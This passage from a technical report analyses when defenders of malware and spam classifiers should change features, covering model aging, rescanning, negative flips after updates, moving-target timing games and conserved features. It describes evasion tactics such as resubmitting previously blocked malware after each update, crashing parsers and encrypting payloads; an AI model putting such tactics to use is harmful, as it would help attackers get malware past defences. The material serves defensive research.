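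The grouped features still aged, but more slowly. Grouping raised the four classifiers' average F1 scores over the year after training by between 9% and 20%, but all four still needed retraining. A follow-up, *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), extended the method to Windows and tested it with five detectors on nearly 340,000 samples.

Switching to grouped features also takes little work if the defender has stored the full list of functions each app calls, because they can look up each function's group without analysing the app again. A defender who stored only whether each app called a few suspicious functions would have to go back to the apps.

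The experiments measured how well the features coped with ordinary changes in malware, but did not include an adversary who knew how the functions were grouped. Such an adversary would gain little by swapping one function for a close equivalent, but could still add calls that are common in harmless apps, as attackers did in the tests of moving defences.

### Rescanning what the old classifier cleared

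EMBER2024 provides direct evidence that scanning files again can find malware. Joyce and colleagues collected reports on files within a day of their first appearance on VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They checked again at least 90 days after that first appearance, and made sure that every apparently harmless file had a new scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest.

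Researchers found 6,315 files that no antivirus product had flagged at first but that later met the standard for malware. The antivirus companies had updated their products in the meantime, but the researchers don't know which updates led to the new detections. New signatures for known files may explain most of them, so the result supports rescanning in general but only weakly supports rescanning with new features.

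A classifier using EMBER2024's new feature set still had trouble detecting those files. The researchers mixed them with harmless files and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.02 here. The classifier scored 0.997 on ordinary test files but only 0.572 on the evasive ones, even though its training data covered 52 of the 64 weeks in which the evasive files appeared.

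Scoring old files is quick once the features are ready. The raw-byte classifier in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* could process 1,000 files a second on one data-centre GPU, so 10 million would take under three hours. Checking the alarms takes much longer. EMBER2024's main classifier caught 94.5% of ordinary malware at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, rescanning 8 million cleared files would produce about 80,000 false alarms, which would take 13,333 hours to check, four times as long as the relabelling in the earlier example.

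A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but they can still outnumber the malware found, because few of the files that the old classifier cleared are malicious. Suppose one cleared file in 2,000 is malicious, and the new classifier catches half of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless files. Analysts would find 2,000 malicious files among about 10,000 alarms. They could check the highest-scoring files first and stop when they find too little malware to justify the time.

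The value of a discovery in old data depends on what is found. A spam message from last year has already done its damage, although finding it may expose an account that is still sending spam. Malware found on a computer may still be running there. A regulator looking for secret AI training could find a violation in old readings that still matters years later. Evaders who know that the regulator keeps raw readings have to worry about features not yet invented, which may deter some of them even if the regulator rarely rescans anything.

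## What new blind spots can a change of features open?

Rescanning can find malware that the old classifier cleared, but the new classifier may also clear malware that the old one caught. Suppose the old classifier catches 950 of 1,000 known malicious files and the new one catches 960. The old classifier could have caught all 40 of the files that the new one misses.

| | New classifier catches it | New classifier misses it | Total |
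|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier caught it | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old classifier missed it | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The detection rate rises from 95% to 96%, the net result of 40 gains and 30 losses. This small improvement hides the losses, called negative flips, which are items that the old classifier judged correctly and the new one gets wrong.

The two detection rates don't determine the number of negative flips. If the old classifier caught 950 files and the new one caught 960, there could be anywhere from no negative flips, if the new one caught everything the old one did and ten files more, to 40, if the old one caught every file that the new one misses. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy disagree on anything from 1% to 19% of items. To count the flips, the defender has to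 compare the verdicts file by file.

An adversary can do the same by keeping the malware that the old classifier blocked and submitting it again after each update. Of the 950 blocked files, 30 now pass, so about one attempt in 32 succeeds. The adversary doesn't need to disguise the files or know the features. Anyone who can run the product on their own computer can test the whole collection without alerting the defender.

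Many antivirus products also block exact copies of known malware, whatever the classifier's verdict. But Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, point out that slight modifications defeat this matching. Once a few altered files get through, the adversary can look for what they have in common and make more like them. Thirty flips from one malware family would therefore be more dangerous than thirty unrelated ones.

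### Evidence that the new features leave out

The simplest cause of a new blind spot is that the old features captured something the new ones don't. Suppose the owner of the email filter replaces the number of links with the share of recipients who are strangers:

score = 10 × share of strangers − (account age ÷ 100)

A fraudster advertises a fake job from a ten-day-old account and sends a message with six links to everyone who replies. The old filter scored such a message 5.9 and blocked it. The new formula gives it −0.1, so it passes, because every recipient has already written to the sender.

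Real feature sets can also lose detail when they are revised. The third version of the EMBER features has 187 more entries than the second, but Joyce and colleagues gave fewer entries to the names of a program's sections. They don't compare the two versions on the same files, so we don't know how many classifications flip.

Adding features without removing any can also cause flips, because training may change how the classifier weighs the existing features. Harmless items can flip too, and the conference invitation that the three-feature email filter blocked was a negative flip of this kind.

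### Fewer features and easier substitutes

A defender who shortens the feature list may make evasion easier even if accuracy on old data hardly changes. Suppose a filter blocks any message that contains at least two of the words "money", "cash", "prize" and "award". A spammer who changes "money" to "cash" and "prize" to "award" is still blocked, because both replacements are on the list. If the defender cuts the list to "money" and "prize", because old spam mostly used those two, the same changes get the message past the filter.

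Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, studied this problem. Feature cross-substitution means achieving the same end with one feature in place of another. Earlier models measured an attacker's cost by adding up the changes to a message:

cost = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here xᵢ is feature i in the message the attacker wanted to send, x′ᵢ is the same feature in the altered version, and aᵢ is how much that feature matters to the attacker. If each word has a weight of 1, replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of 2, because it removes one word and adds another. Li and Vorobeychik set the cost of swapping equivalent features to zero. Their attacker can make a limited number of queries and gives up if the successful disguise with the lowest cost is still above the attacker's limit, so zero-cost swaps allow many more attacks.

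They trained four types of classifier on two collections of email and one of web advertisements. For the largest collection, a set of Enron emails, they used between 5 and 1,000 features, each time choosing those whose frequency differed most between spam and legitimate mail. Simulated attackers then rewrote the malicious test items.

The error rate without attackers stopped improving after a certain number of features, which is where a designer would normally stop adding them. The best number tended to be higher when attackers were present. Evasion could account for most of the errors when much of the mail was malicious, and larger groups of equivalent features made evasion worse.

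The simulated attackers were probably somewhat too strong, because the main email tests treated words as equivalent if they differed by up to two letters, which could include "cash" and "wish". The results are better evidence about misspellings than about synonyms.

Their simpler remedy is to use one feature for each group of equivalents, such as whether a message contains any word for money, so that swapping one equivalent for another doesn't change the feature. APIGraph applied much the same idea to Android functions. On the Enron emails, the simpler remedy often did much better than two earlier methods designed to resist adversaries, but it did relatively poorly on the other email collection. It also depends on the defender listing the right equivalents.

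The other remedy models the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier by anticipating how each attacker will respond, with a penalty for unnecessary features. This method clearly outperformed the alternatives on all three datasets. It selected more features when the attackers had more queries, which supports the earlier warning that holding features in reserve can make the deployed classifier easier to evade.

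### Rare attacks and retired features

A new feature helps only if the classifier has enough examples to learn what it means. Ghiani and colleagues dropped any yes-or-no feature whose variance was below 0.001. In a training set of 5,000 apps, that removes every feature present in five apps or fewer. About 500 of the apps were malicious, so the rule would have discarded a permission that appeared in five malicious apps and no harmless ones, even though that permission would have identified 1% of the malware. Defenders need some rule like this to keep the number of features manageable, but it makes rare attacks harder to detect.

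Many kinds of malware are rare. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in EMBER2024, and 3,124 of them had five or fewer files. Their classifier's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.899 on 75 families missing from its training data, compared with 0.997 on the whole test set. Some of that drop occurred because this measure falls when malware makes up a smaller share of the files, and that share was under 1% in the test on missing families, compared with half in the whole test set.

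A change of features makes the shortage worse if the defender has not kept the raw data from old attacks.

Old attacks can also return after the defender removes the features that stopped them. Image spam declined once filters started examining pictures. If the picture features later rarely affect a verdict because they deter spammers from sending images, an engineer might think they are useless and remove them to save computing time. Spammers could then use images again.

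A classifier can also stop detecting old attacks when its features stay the same but the old examples leave its training data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022) was among the first studies of it in malware detection. According to *MADAR* (2025), that study found most existing remedies inadequate, though mixing old examples back into the training data worked better than the others. Old attacks stay relevant on Android, where a few malware families dominate for years and new variants keep appearing.

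### Extraction code that fails

New features need new code, which can have faults. In February 2024 the security company CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the method's definition listed 21 inputs but the code supplied only 20. Testing didn't reveal the mismatch, partly because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input.

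On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in an input missing from the list its software received. The software tried to read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the update crippled millions of devices. The fault lay in the handling of hand-written rules, not in CrowdStrike's machine-learning models, but a classifier's new input could easily go wrong in the same way. CrowdStrike now tests every input with rules that use it.

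Attackers can also cause failures on purpose. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) concludes that every released PDF malware detector has weaknesses in its classifier, its feature extractor or its parser, the code that reads a file's structure. It warns that malformed files may crash the parser. If the system lets a file through whenever extraction fails, an attacker can evade detection by causing such a crash.

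Many malicious Windows programs don't parse correctly, so Joyce and colleagues gave the new version of EMBER 88 features that record parsing errors and warnings. But when a file can't be parsed at all, the classifier has to rely mainly on general features such as byte counts and text patterns. An attacker who finds a file that Windows will run but the parser can't read could hide most of the other evidence from the classifier.

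### How often do updates cause negative flips?

The security studies that count negative flips keep the features fixed and change only the model or its training data. A change of features usually also involves retraining, so it may well cause more flips than these studies found.

David Krisiloff of the security company FireEye measured the effect on Windows malware in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (2019). He trained a classifier on files from January to August 2017, then added the files it had misclassified in September and October and retrained it. On files from November and December, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new classifier misclassified 246 files that the old one had classified correctly, 0.12% of the test set. It corrected about three old mistakes for each new one.

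Ghiani and colleagues found higher rates for Android malware. They updated classifiers every three months on two collections of apps, ELSA and TESSERACT, and after each update tested the classifier on apps from that period and all earlier ones. The table gives averages for malicious apps.

| Training method | Negative flips, ELSA | Malware caught, ELSA | Negative flips, TESSERACT | Malware caught, TESSERACT |
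|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest apps only | 3.17% | 84.0% | 2.92% | 84.9% |
| Newest apps only, with a penalty for flips | 1.05% | 83.7% | 1.75% | 81.3% |
| All apps so far | 1.16% | 87.1% | 0.54% | 92.3% |

Other classifiers had higher flip rates, about 6% for a simple linear model trained only on the newest apps and 7.08% for a neural network that read each app's instructions. Ghiani and colleagues describe these rates as shares of previously detected malware, but their formula divides by all the malware tested. In the earlier example, that would mean dividing the 30 flips by 1,000 instead of 950.

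Harmless apps flipped less often than malicious ones, at a rate of 0.48% on ELSA for the classifier trained on the newest apps. But ELSA has nine harmless apps for every malicious one, so about 43 harmless apps would be newly flagged for every 32 malicious apps newly missed.

Flips were more common when the classifier had to name the malware's family and learned ten new families at each update, with average rates of 5% to 19% depending on the method. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) offers an explanation based on image classification. New categories reduce the margin by which the right answer beats the others, so a slight shift in the boundary can make a correct answer wrong.

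### What it costs to prevent them

The penalty in the table works by keeping the new classifier's outputs close to the old one's. For each training item, it adds an amount proportional to

(α + β × cᵢ) × ½ ‖f(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)‖²

where f and f_old are the new and old classifiers' outputs, and cᵢ is 1 if the old classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. Because the formula compares outputs, the two classifiers could use different features, as long as the defender can compute both sets for the training items.

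On ELSA, the penalty cut flips by two-thirds with almost no loss of detection. It did worse on TESSERACT, especially when Ghiani and colleagues tested each classifier on current and future apps. In that test, flips fell from 2.09% to 0.76%, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 70.8% to 61.9%. Few defenders would accept that trade. For the neural network that took instructions as input, the penalty halved flips but reduced the share of malware caught from 76.3% to 63.9%.

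Their settings may explain some of the loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the penalty had a weight of 1.5 where the old classifier had been right and 1 where it had been wrong, so it also discouraged the new classifier from correcting old mistakes.

Training on all the apps seen so far did better than the penalty on nearly every measure in the table. Ghiani and colleagues consider this impractical for antivirus companies, which receive hundreds of thousands of new samples a day. But a defender who changes features generally has to compute the new ones for stored data and train from scratch anyway, so including old attacks should add relatively little work.

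Krisiloff tried two methods that use fewer resources. Adding 100 decision trees to the old classifier's 1,000 reduced the new mistakes from 246 to 113, with 99.34% accuracy, but this works only if the features stay the same. The other method, which can handle new features, trains a new classifier and gives less weight to files that the old one misclassified. New mistakes fell to 0.09% of files, and accuracy rose to 99.38%, perhaps because some of the misclassified files had the wrong labels. After an attack, though, the misclassified files include the adversary's disguised ones, which a defender would not want the new classifier to neglect.

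Preventing ordinary flips can also make a classifier easier to attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, using seven image classifiers built to resist attacks. They counted a robustness negative flip when they could find a successful attack on an image under the new model but not under the old one. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of images flipped this way.

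They then tried three ways to reduce flips across ten updates. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with simply installing the newer model.

| Training method | Ordinary negative flips | Robustness negative flips | Errors on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, trained on ordinary images | −1.58 | +11.05 | +15.14 |
| Penalty, trained on attacked images | −1.12 | +2.16 | +4.38 |
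| Robustness-congruent training | −1.00 | −0.18 | +0.29 |

Robustness-congruent training also uses attacked images. It keeps the new model close to the old one only on attacks that the old one resisted, and close to the newer, more robust model otherwise. It avoided the damage, but it reduced robustness flips by only about four of the 2,000 test images.

The penalty may not fully explain the first row. Angioni and colleagues trained the newer model further on ordinary images, which could have weakened its resistance to attacks even without a penalty. They didn't test the effect of that training separately. Their results still give a defender good reason to measure resistance to attacks again after any attempt to reduce flips.

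### Testing on archived attacks and running both classifiers

The most direct safeguard is to keep old attacks and test every new classifier on them. In the opening example, this would reveal all 30 flips before the adversary could exploit them. The archive must hold the original files, not just their old feature values. Some files should also stay out of the training data, because a classifier may classify its training examples correctly and still miss close variants.

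Testing a classifier on a rare kind of attack takes more than a few examples. If the new classifier misses 5% of a family and the archive contains 20 files from it, there is a 36% chance that the classifier will detect all 20 and the test will show no misses. With 100 files, the chance is under 1%. Old evasion attacks are also a weak test, because attackers tuned them to the old classifier. Angioni and colleagues built new attacks against each model, and a defender should do the same.

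An apparent flip between the two classifiers may reflect a changed label, unless the defender uses the same labels for both. *Maat* (2020) found that almost 85% of the Android apps in one collection had at least one antivirus verdict change on VirusTotal within two weeks. Some products, including BitDefender, also labelled apps less accurately after VirusTotal changed the versions of them it used.

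An archive contains only known attacks, so the defender can also run both classifiers on new items, acting on the old one's results and only recording the new one's. In the 1,000-file example, analysts would have 70 differences to check. Live traffic would produce many more, because most of it is harmless. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 harmless files a day, independently of the other, their results will differ on 1,980. At ten minutes each, checking one day's differences would take 330 hours, so most defenders would have to check a sample.

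Running the old and new classifiers side by side can't reveal the ten files that both miss, or changed verdicts on attacks that nobody is currently sending. It does help find faulty feature-extraction code, provided that a crash in the new code can't take down the whole system. CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small group of machines first and withdraws them if problems appear.

### Flagging an item if either classifier does

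A defender can also run both classifiers and flag any file that either one flags. In the example, this would catch 990 of the 1,000 malicious files, including all 30 negative flips.

The price is more false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a harmless item is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or 1.99%

That is 1,990 false alarms per 100,000 harmless files instead of 1,000. The combined rate could range from 1%, if both classifiers made the same mistakes, to 2%, if their mistakes never overlapped. To keep it at 1% with independent mistakes, the defender would have to set each classifier to flag only about 0.5% of harmless files, and each would then miss more malware.

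Different classifiers often miss the same attacks, which reduces the benefit of combining them. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) gives detection rates of 95% for McAfee's antivirus product and 90% for Symantec's on the same malware. If their misses were independent, the two together would catch 99.5%, but they caught 96%. Adding Kaspersky's product raised this only to 98%. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes earlier research that found groups of antivirus products with highly correlated verdicts and attributed some of the correlation to companies copying one another's labels. An old and a new classifier from the same company may have even more misses in common, especially if they share training data.

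Another option is to choose between the old and new verdicts for each item, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists among current remedies for flips. But it is hard to know which verdict to trust. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in language models, including low confidence and large differences between the old and new versions' outputs, and, as its title indicates, found none that worked universally.

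Flagging an item if any detector flags it has worked well against real attackers. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, which won the defenders' part of a Microsoft competition. Alongside classifiers that used different features, PEberus had rules for known malware, checks for content hidden in unused parts of a file, and a check for files similar to ones it had already blocked. It stayed within the competition's limit of 1% false positives, so adding detectors doesn't have to raise false positives beyond what is normally allowed. Five attackers tried to disguise 50 malicious programs. Of the disguised programs they submitted that still worked, 23% got past PEberus, compared with 58% for the runner-up and 94% for a standard classifier.

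Quiring and colleagues recorded only the files that PEberus judged malicious, because comparing new files with harmless ones might have pushed false alarms over the limit. Recording every submitted file would have helped them notice an attacker testing many similar versions.

One team still got all 50 programs past PEberus by encrypting the malicious part of each file. Every detector in the system examined files without running them, so none could read the encrypted part. Quiring and colleagues had ruled out running the files because the competition required a verdict within five seconds.

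## How often should features change, and when is another defence better?

Changing features costs money and can open new blind spots, so the defender needs a way to decide whether a change is worthwhile. A rough calculation uses three quantities: the number of days L an adversary needs to learn a feature set well enough to evade it, the damage D for each day the defender keeps the set after that, and the cost C of each change, which covers extraction, labelling, testing and other re-analysis work.

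If the defender changes features every T days, and T is at least L, each period contains T − L exposed days and one change. The average daily cost is

[C + D(T − L)] ÷ T = D + (C − DL) ÷ T

A defender who never changes features loses D a day, so the fraction on the right is what changing adds to or subtracts from that daily loss. If C is less than DL, the fraction is negative and the saving grows as T gets shorter, so the best period is L. Changing sooner than that would mean incurring C more often to interrupt an adversary who hasn't finished learning. If C is greater than DL, each change costs more than the damage it prevents, and the defender should leave the features alone.

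Suppose a change costs $60,000 and an exposed day costs $5,000.

| Days the adversary needs (L) | Daily cost of changing every L days | Daily cost of never changing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| 12 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 30 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 60 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The break-even point is C ÷ D, or 12 days. As adversaries get faster, the defender should change features more often until L reaches 12 days, and then stop changing them.

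New blind spots raise the cost of changing. If they cost B a day for as long as the defender keeps changing features, changing pays only when C ÷ L + B is less than D. With L at 30 days, B must be below $3,000. If analysts instead find and close each blind spot after ten days, the defender can add ten days of damage to C. At $3,000 a day, this would raise C to $90,000 and increase the daily cost of changing from $2,000 to $3,000.

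### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that each change forces the adversary to start learning the features from scratch. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) makes the same assumption about moving target defences in general, but the experiments with classifiers give it little support. Khasawneh and colleagues' attacker could pick the right feature type from a short list, and disguises in *MAB-Malware* often also worked against a classifier with different features. Suppose the adversary needs 30 days to learn the original feature set, 20 for its replacement and 10 for the one after that. The first change gives 20 days of protection, worth $100,000, and costs $60,000. The second would cost the same but give only 10 days, worth $50,000, so the defender should stop after one change.

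The rule also assumes that exposure jumps from nothing to total on day L. An adversary may gain ground gradually, as in the multi-stage information leaks for which Farhang and Grossklags (2016) study the best time to reset a system's defences. If the damage rises steadily from zero to $5,000 a day over 30 days, the average daily cost of changing every T days, for T up to 30, is

C ÷ T + DT ÷ 60

The daily cost is lowest, at roughly $4,470, when T = √(60C ÷ D), or about 27 days. The saving from changing features falls from $3,000 to about $530 a day.

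The hardest quantity to know is L itself. Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, in *When to Reset Your Keys*, treat the time an attack needs as random and look for the period with the lowest average loss. With damage in proportion to the exposed time, their rule becomes

[C + D × average exposed days in a period of T days] ÷ T

Suppose L is equally likely to be 10 or 50 days. Its average is still 30, but changing every 30 days costs about $3,670 a day, because half of the periods include 20 exposed days. Changing every 50 days is cheapest, at $3,200 a day. Not knowing L adds $1,200 a day to the defender's costs and makes it better to change less often.

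In Zheng and colleagues' paper, the defender doesn't know the odds either and has to learn the best period from experience. At each change, the defender finds out whether and when the attacker got in, and so can work out how shorter periods would have done. If the attacker got in on day 20 of 50, a 30-day period would have had ten exposed days and a 15-day period none. The algorithm keeps testing the longest period that still looks promising and discards those that do clearly worse.

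They have in mind services such as Facebook, which can pool evidence from thousands of compromised accounts. A defender who changes features can't experiment as freely. The security data that Sethi and Kantardzic examined allowed only two to seven separate feature sets, so a defender might run out of sets before learning much about when to change them.

An adversary may also take longer to learn some feature sets than others. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, let each configuration of a system have its own attack time and switching costs, and argue that a single fixed period then works poorly. Suppose a defender alternates between a set that takes 40 days to learn and one that takes 15. Keeping each set until the adversary has learned it costs about $2,200 a day, while the best single period for both, 40 days, costs about $3,100. A later model, *Spatial-Temporal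 Moving Target Defense* (2020), finds that the best period lengthens as switching costs rise relative to the damage from attacks.

### Regular and random timing in FlipIt

An adversary can also choose when to act. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models security as a game in which two players compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a computer. Either player can take control at any time by making a move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who had control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for their moves, averaged over time.

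In a FlipIt model of a classifier, the defender would move by changing features and the adversary by learning the new ones. The model doesn't match exactly, because moves in FlipIt take effect at once, so the time spent learning features has to count as part of the adversary's cost.

Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time. The defender makes α₀ moves a day and the attacker makes α₁, which is no more than α₀. The attacker moves during a share α₁ ÷ α₀ of the defender's intervals, on average halfway through, so the scores are

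defender = 1 − α₁ ÷ (2α₀) − k₀α₀

attacker = α₁ ÷ (2α₀) − k₁α₁

Here k₀ and k₁ are the costs of a move, measured in days of control. In the earlier example, a $60,000 change costs the defender the equivalent of 12 days of control. Suppose a move costs the attacker the equivalent of 24 days. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender moves every 48 days and the attacker every 96. The attacker has control a quarter of the time, but its moves cost as much as it gains, so it scores zero, while the defender scores 0.5. If the costs were swapped, the defender would score zero.

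The defender could do even better by announcing in advance that it will move slightly more often than every 48 days. An attacker who knows this rate but not the exact days can't make a profit and drops out, which raises the defender's score to almost 0.75.

Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make their own moves easy to carry out, for instance by running servers as virtual machines they can quickly rebuild from a clean copy. Producing new features takes more effort than that. Switching to another set from a prepared pool is easy, but it doesn't erase what the adversary has learned about the pool.

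When the attacker gets no information during the game, regular intervals work better than random ones with the same average length. Random intervals include some long gaps, and the attacker is more likely to move during a long gap than a short one.

The result changes if, by moving, the attacker also learns when the defender last moved. If the defender moves on a regular schedule, the attacker can work out when the next move will come and take control straight after it. The defender keeps spending resources on moves but is almost never in control. A regular schedule then works only if the defender moves so often that the attacker gives up, which in this example means more often than every 24 days.

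An attacker doesn't need to know the schedule in advance. *QFlip* (Oakley and Oprea, 2019) describes a program that starts with no knowledge of its opponent's strategy and learns by trial and error. It can use only the times of its own moves and its opponent's last known move, yet it learns to move immediately after an opponent that moves at regular intervals.

Random timing removes this advantage. If the defender is equally likely to move at any moment, however long it has been since the last move, knowing when that move happened doesn't help the attacker. In van Dijk and colleagues' simulations, a defender who waited a fixed time and then a random time scored 15% to 140% more than one who used random timing alone. When the attacker's penalty for each move was twice the defender's, the defender's score rose from 0.5 to 0.72. The fixed wait helps because it stops the defender from incurring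 two penalties in quick succession.

Whether features should change at random times depends on how the adversary learns of changes. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier variant in which the attacker sees every defensive move immediately but then needs a random amount of time to succeed. Regular intervals are again best in that game, because random timing hides nothing from the attacker and leaves long gaps between changes. If L is 30 days, for example, two 30-day periods have no exposed days, while a 10-day period and a 50-day period have 20 in total.

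A spammer who tests a filter every day is close to this attacker, so changing features on a regular schedule should do little harm. Random timing is more useful against someone who can test only occasionally, because they could use a known schedule to decide when to test.

### Learning when to change

Several researchers have timed changes in network defences using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) models a defender who can restore a system to its original state but incurs a penalty each time. The defender detects only some of the attacker's probes and uses them to estimate the chance that the attacker has taken over the system. Datar and Dujardin prove that the best strategy is to reset the system once this estimate passes a threshold, which their algorithm learns.

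If each probe has a 10% chance of success and the threshold for resetting is a 40% chance of takeover, a defender who sees every probe should reset after the fifth, when that chance reaches 41%. The attacker also has a threshold and should stop probing when a reset looks likely. Datar and Dujardin describe attackers who learn from failed probes, but their proof assumes that every probe has the same chance of success. An attacker working out a classifier's features usually gets closer with each answer.

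In *Mitigating Adversarial Reconnaissance in IoT Anomaly Detection Systems*, Osei, Al Mtawa and Halabi (2024) reduced a dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices to 15 features and trained five small random forests on three features each. All five forests vote on all traffic. If one starts detecting much less than the others, the system treats it as compromised. Once the system has treated at least half of the forests as compromised, it reassigns the features and retrains all five. A learning program can also trigger this earlier.

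When nobody was attacking, the shuffling system was slightly less accurate than a single conventional detector. As attacks succeeded more often, its accuracy fell much less than the conventional detector's. It used more processor time, mostly for retraining, and more memory.

The experiment doesn't show that the program learned good timing. Osei and colleagues cite the rise in its cumulative reward over 250 rounds, but a running total rises whenever the average reward is positive. Their published pseudocode also selects an action and then passes a random one to the game. The reward didn't account for computation, so it gave the program no incentive to limit retraining. The attack added noise to the traffic, which is a weaker test than a disguise designed to get past all five detectors. Such a disguise might also go unnoticed, because all five detection rates would fall together.

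Other learning methods do account for switching costs. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) makes no assumptions about the attacker's strategy and allows for an attacker who knows every configuration used in earlier rounds. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) penalises the defender according to how much the defence changes. This approach suits feature changes, since replacing one feature out of 20 takes less extraction than replacing all of them. But training and testing may take just as long, and the adversary already knows the other 19 features.

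### Changing on a schedule or after an attack

A defender can also wait for evidence of a successful attack before changing anything. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, divide the timing of an attack into protection time, detection time and reaction time. Protection time corresponds to L. If detection and reaction together take R days, each period lasts L + R days and the average daily cost is

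(C + DR) ÷ (L + R)

With L at 30 days and R at 5, waiting for an attack costs about $2,430 a day. A schedule would cost $2,000 a day, but only if the defender knew L. If L is equally likely to be 10 or 50 days, waiting still costs about $2,430 a day, while the best schedule costs $3,200. Waiting is no longer cheaper if detection and reaction take 20 days or more.

Waiting has the same break-even point as the original rule, since the formula gives less than D only when C is less than DL. Fast detection can't make a change worthwhile if the adversary learns the next feature set too quickly. But a defender who waits makes no changes while no attacks succeed, and avoiding those changes could matter more than anything in the formula if skilled adversaries are rare.

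A defender who waits for an attack before changing features may never notice one, especially if it uses data nullification. The defender could therefore change features after a detected attack, or after a set maximum period if none is detected. Each unnecessary change prompted by a false alarm costs $60,000, so the defender should use labelled items to confirm an attack before paying for new features.

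### Features an attack cannot lose

Another defence can help by reducing the damage D or lengthening L in the rule, which affects whether changing features is still worth the cost. Suppose a stronger classifier cuts the damage after exposure from $5,000 to $1,500 a day. That saves more than changing features every 30 days would. Those changes would no longer be worthwhile, because they would cost $2,000 a day to prevent $1,500 a day in damage. A defence that doubles L from 10 to 20 days makes changing features worthwhile when it wasn't before.

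The most direct way to reduce the damage is to rely on features that an attacker can't fake. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function. For instance, removing the JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF may stop the attack from running. A defender could publish such features, because knowing them doesn't help the attacker remove them.

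Tong and colleagues tested four PDF malware detectors. Two used yes-or-no features of the file's structure, one with 6,087 features and one with 961. The other two were versions of PDFRate. The main attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserted, deleted and swapped parts of a malicious PDF, ran the result to check that it was still malicious, and kept the versions that the detector scored as safer.

They then trained the detectors on simulated attacks that altered feature values without building real PDFs. This protected the PDFRate detectors against EvadeML but did not protect the structural detectors. When they repeated the training with the conserved features held fixed in the simulated attacks, the structural detectors also resisted EvadeML. Some of the earlier training had gone into defending against disguises that no working malware could use.

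Detectors trained on files produced by EvadeML resisted EvadeML but were vulnerable to other attacks. Similarly, vaccination had protected PDFRate only against the disguise used in the vaccination. Detectors trained on simulated attacks with conserved features resisted all the attacks tested, including some designed to defeat conserved features.

This is good evidence that a defender should try stronger training before switching to new features. But conserved features can be hard to find. Tong and colleagues show that ordinary statistical methods miss them, so they had to write an algorithm to find them automatically. Malware that works in a new way may not need the same features. Many conserved features also occur in harmless files, so the classifier still needs other evidence. The phrase "by itself" matters in the definition because an attacker may be able to replace a conserved feature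 with something else that does the same job.

A defender who changes features can keep the conserved features in every feature set and change only the rest. Overlap between feature sets matters less when an attacker can't alter the shared features. Rahman and Tajdari hoped that energy use would be a conserved feature for detecting AI training.

### Spreading the weight over many features

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, made the Android malware detector Drebin harder to evade without finding new features. Drebin adds up weighted yes-or-no features. An attacker who knows the weights will alter the most heavily weighted features first, so spreading the weight more evenly forces the attacker to alter more features.

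Suppose an app has five suspicious features and the detector flags any total above 4.

| Weights | Total | Features to hide before the app passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 3 |

A defender can make the weights more even by limiting how large any weight may become during training. This adds little work and needs no new data. Demontis and colleagues report that their method withstood attacks better than existing methods, including others designed for security, and detected only slightly less malware when there was no attack. It also gave some protection against a commercial tool that disguises an app's code.

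An attacker who can alter enough features will still evade detection. Demontis and colleagues also excluded attacks that encrypt or thoroughly scramble the malicious code, since no weighting of features helps if the detector can't read the code. They argue that such methods leave traces, and that a defender who finds them should run the app and observe it.

A defender can train the classifier to weight features evenly each time the features change, but this conflicts with splitting features into several sets or holding some in reserve. Both methods leave fewer features in the active classifier, so each feature must carry more of the weight. A defender with only 20 useful features may be better off weighting all of them evenly than switching between two groups of ten.

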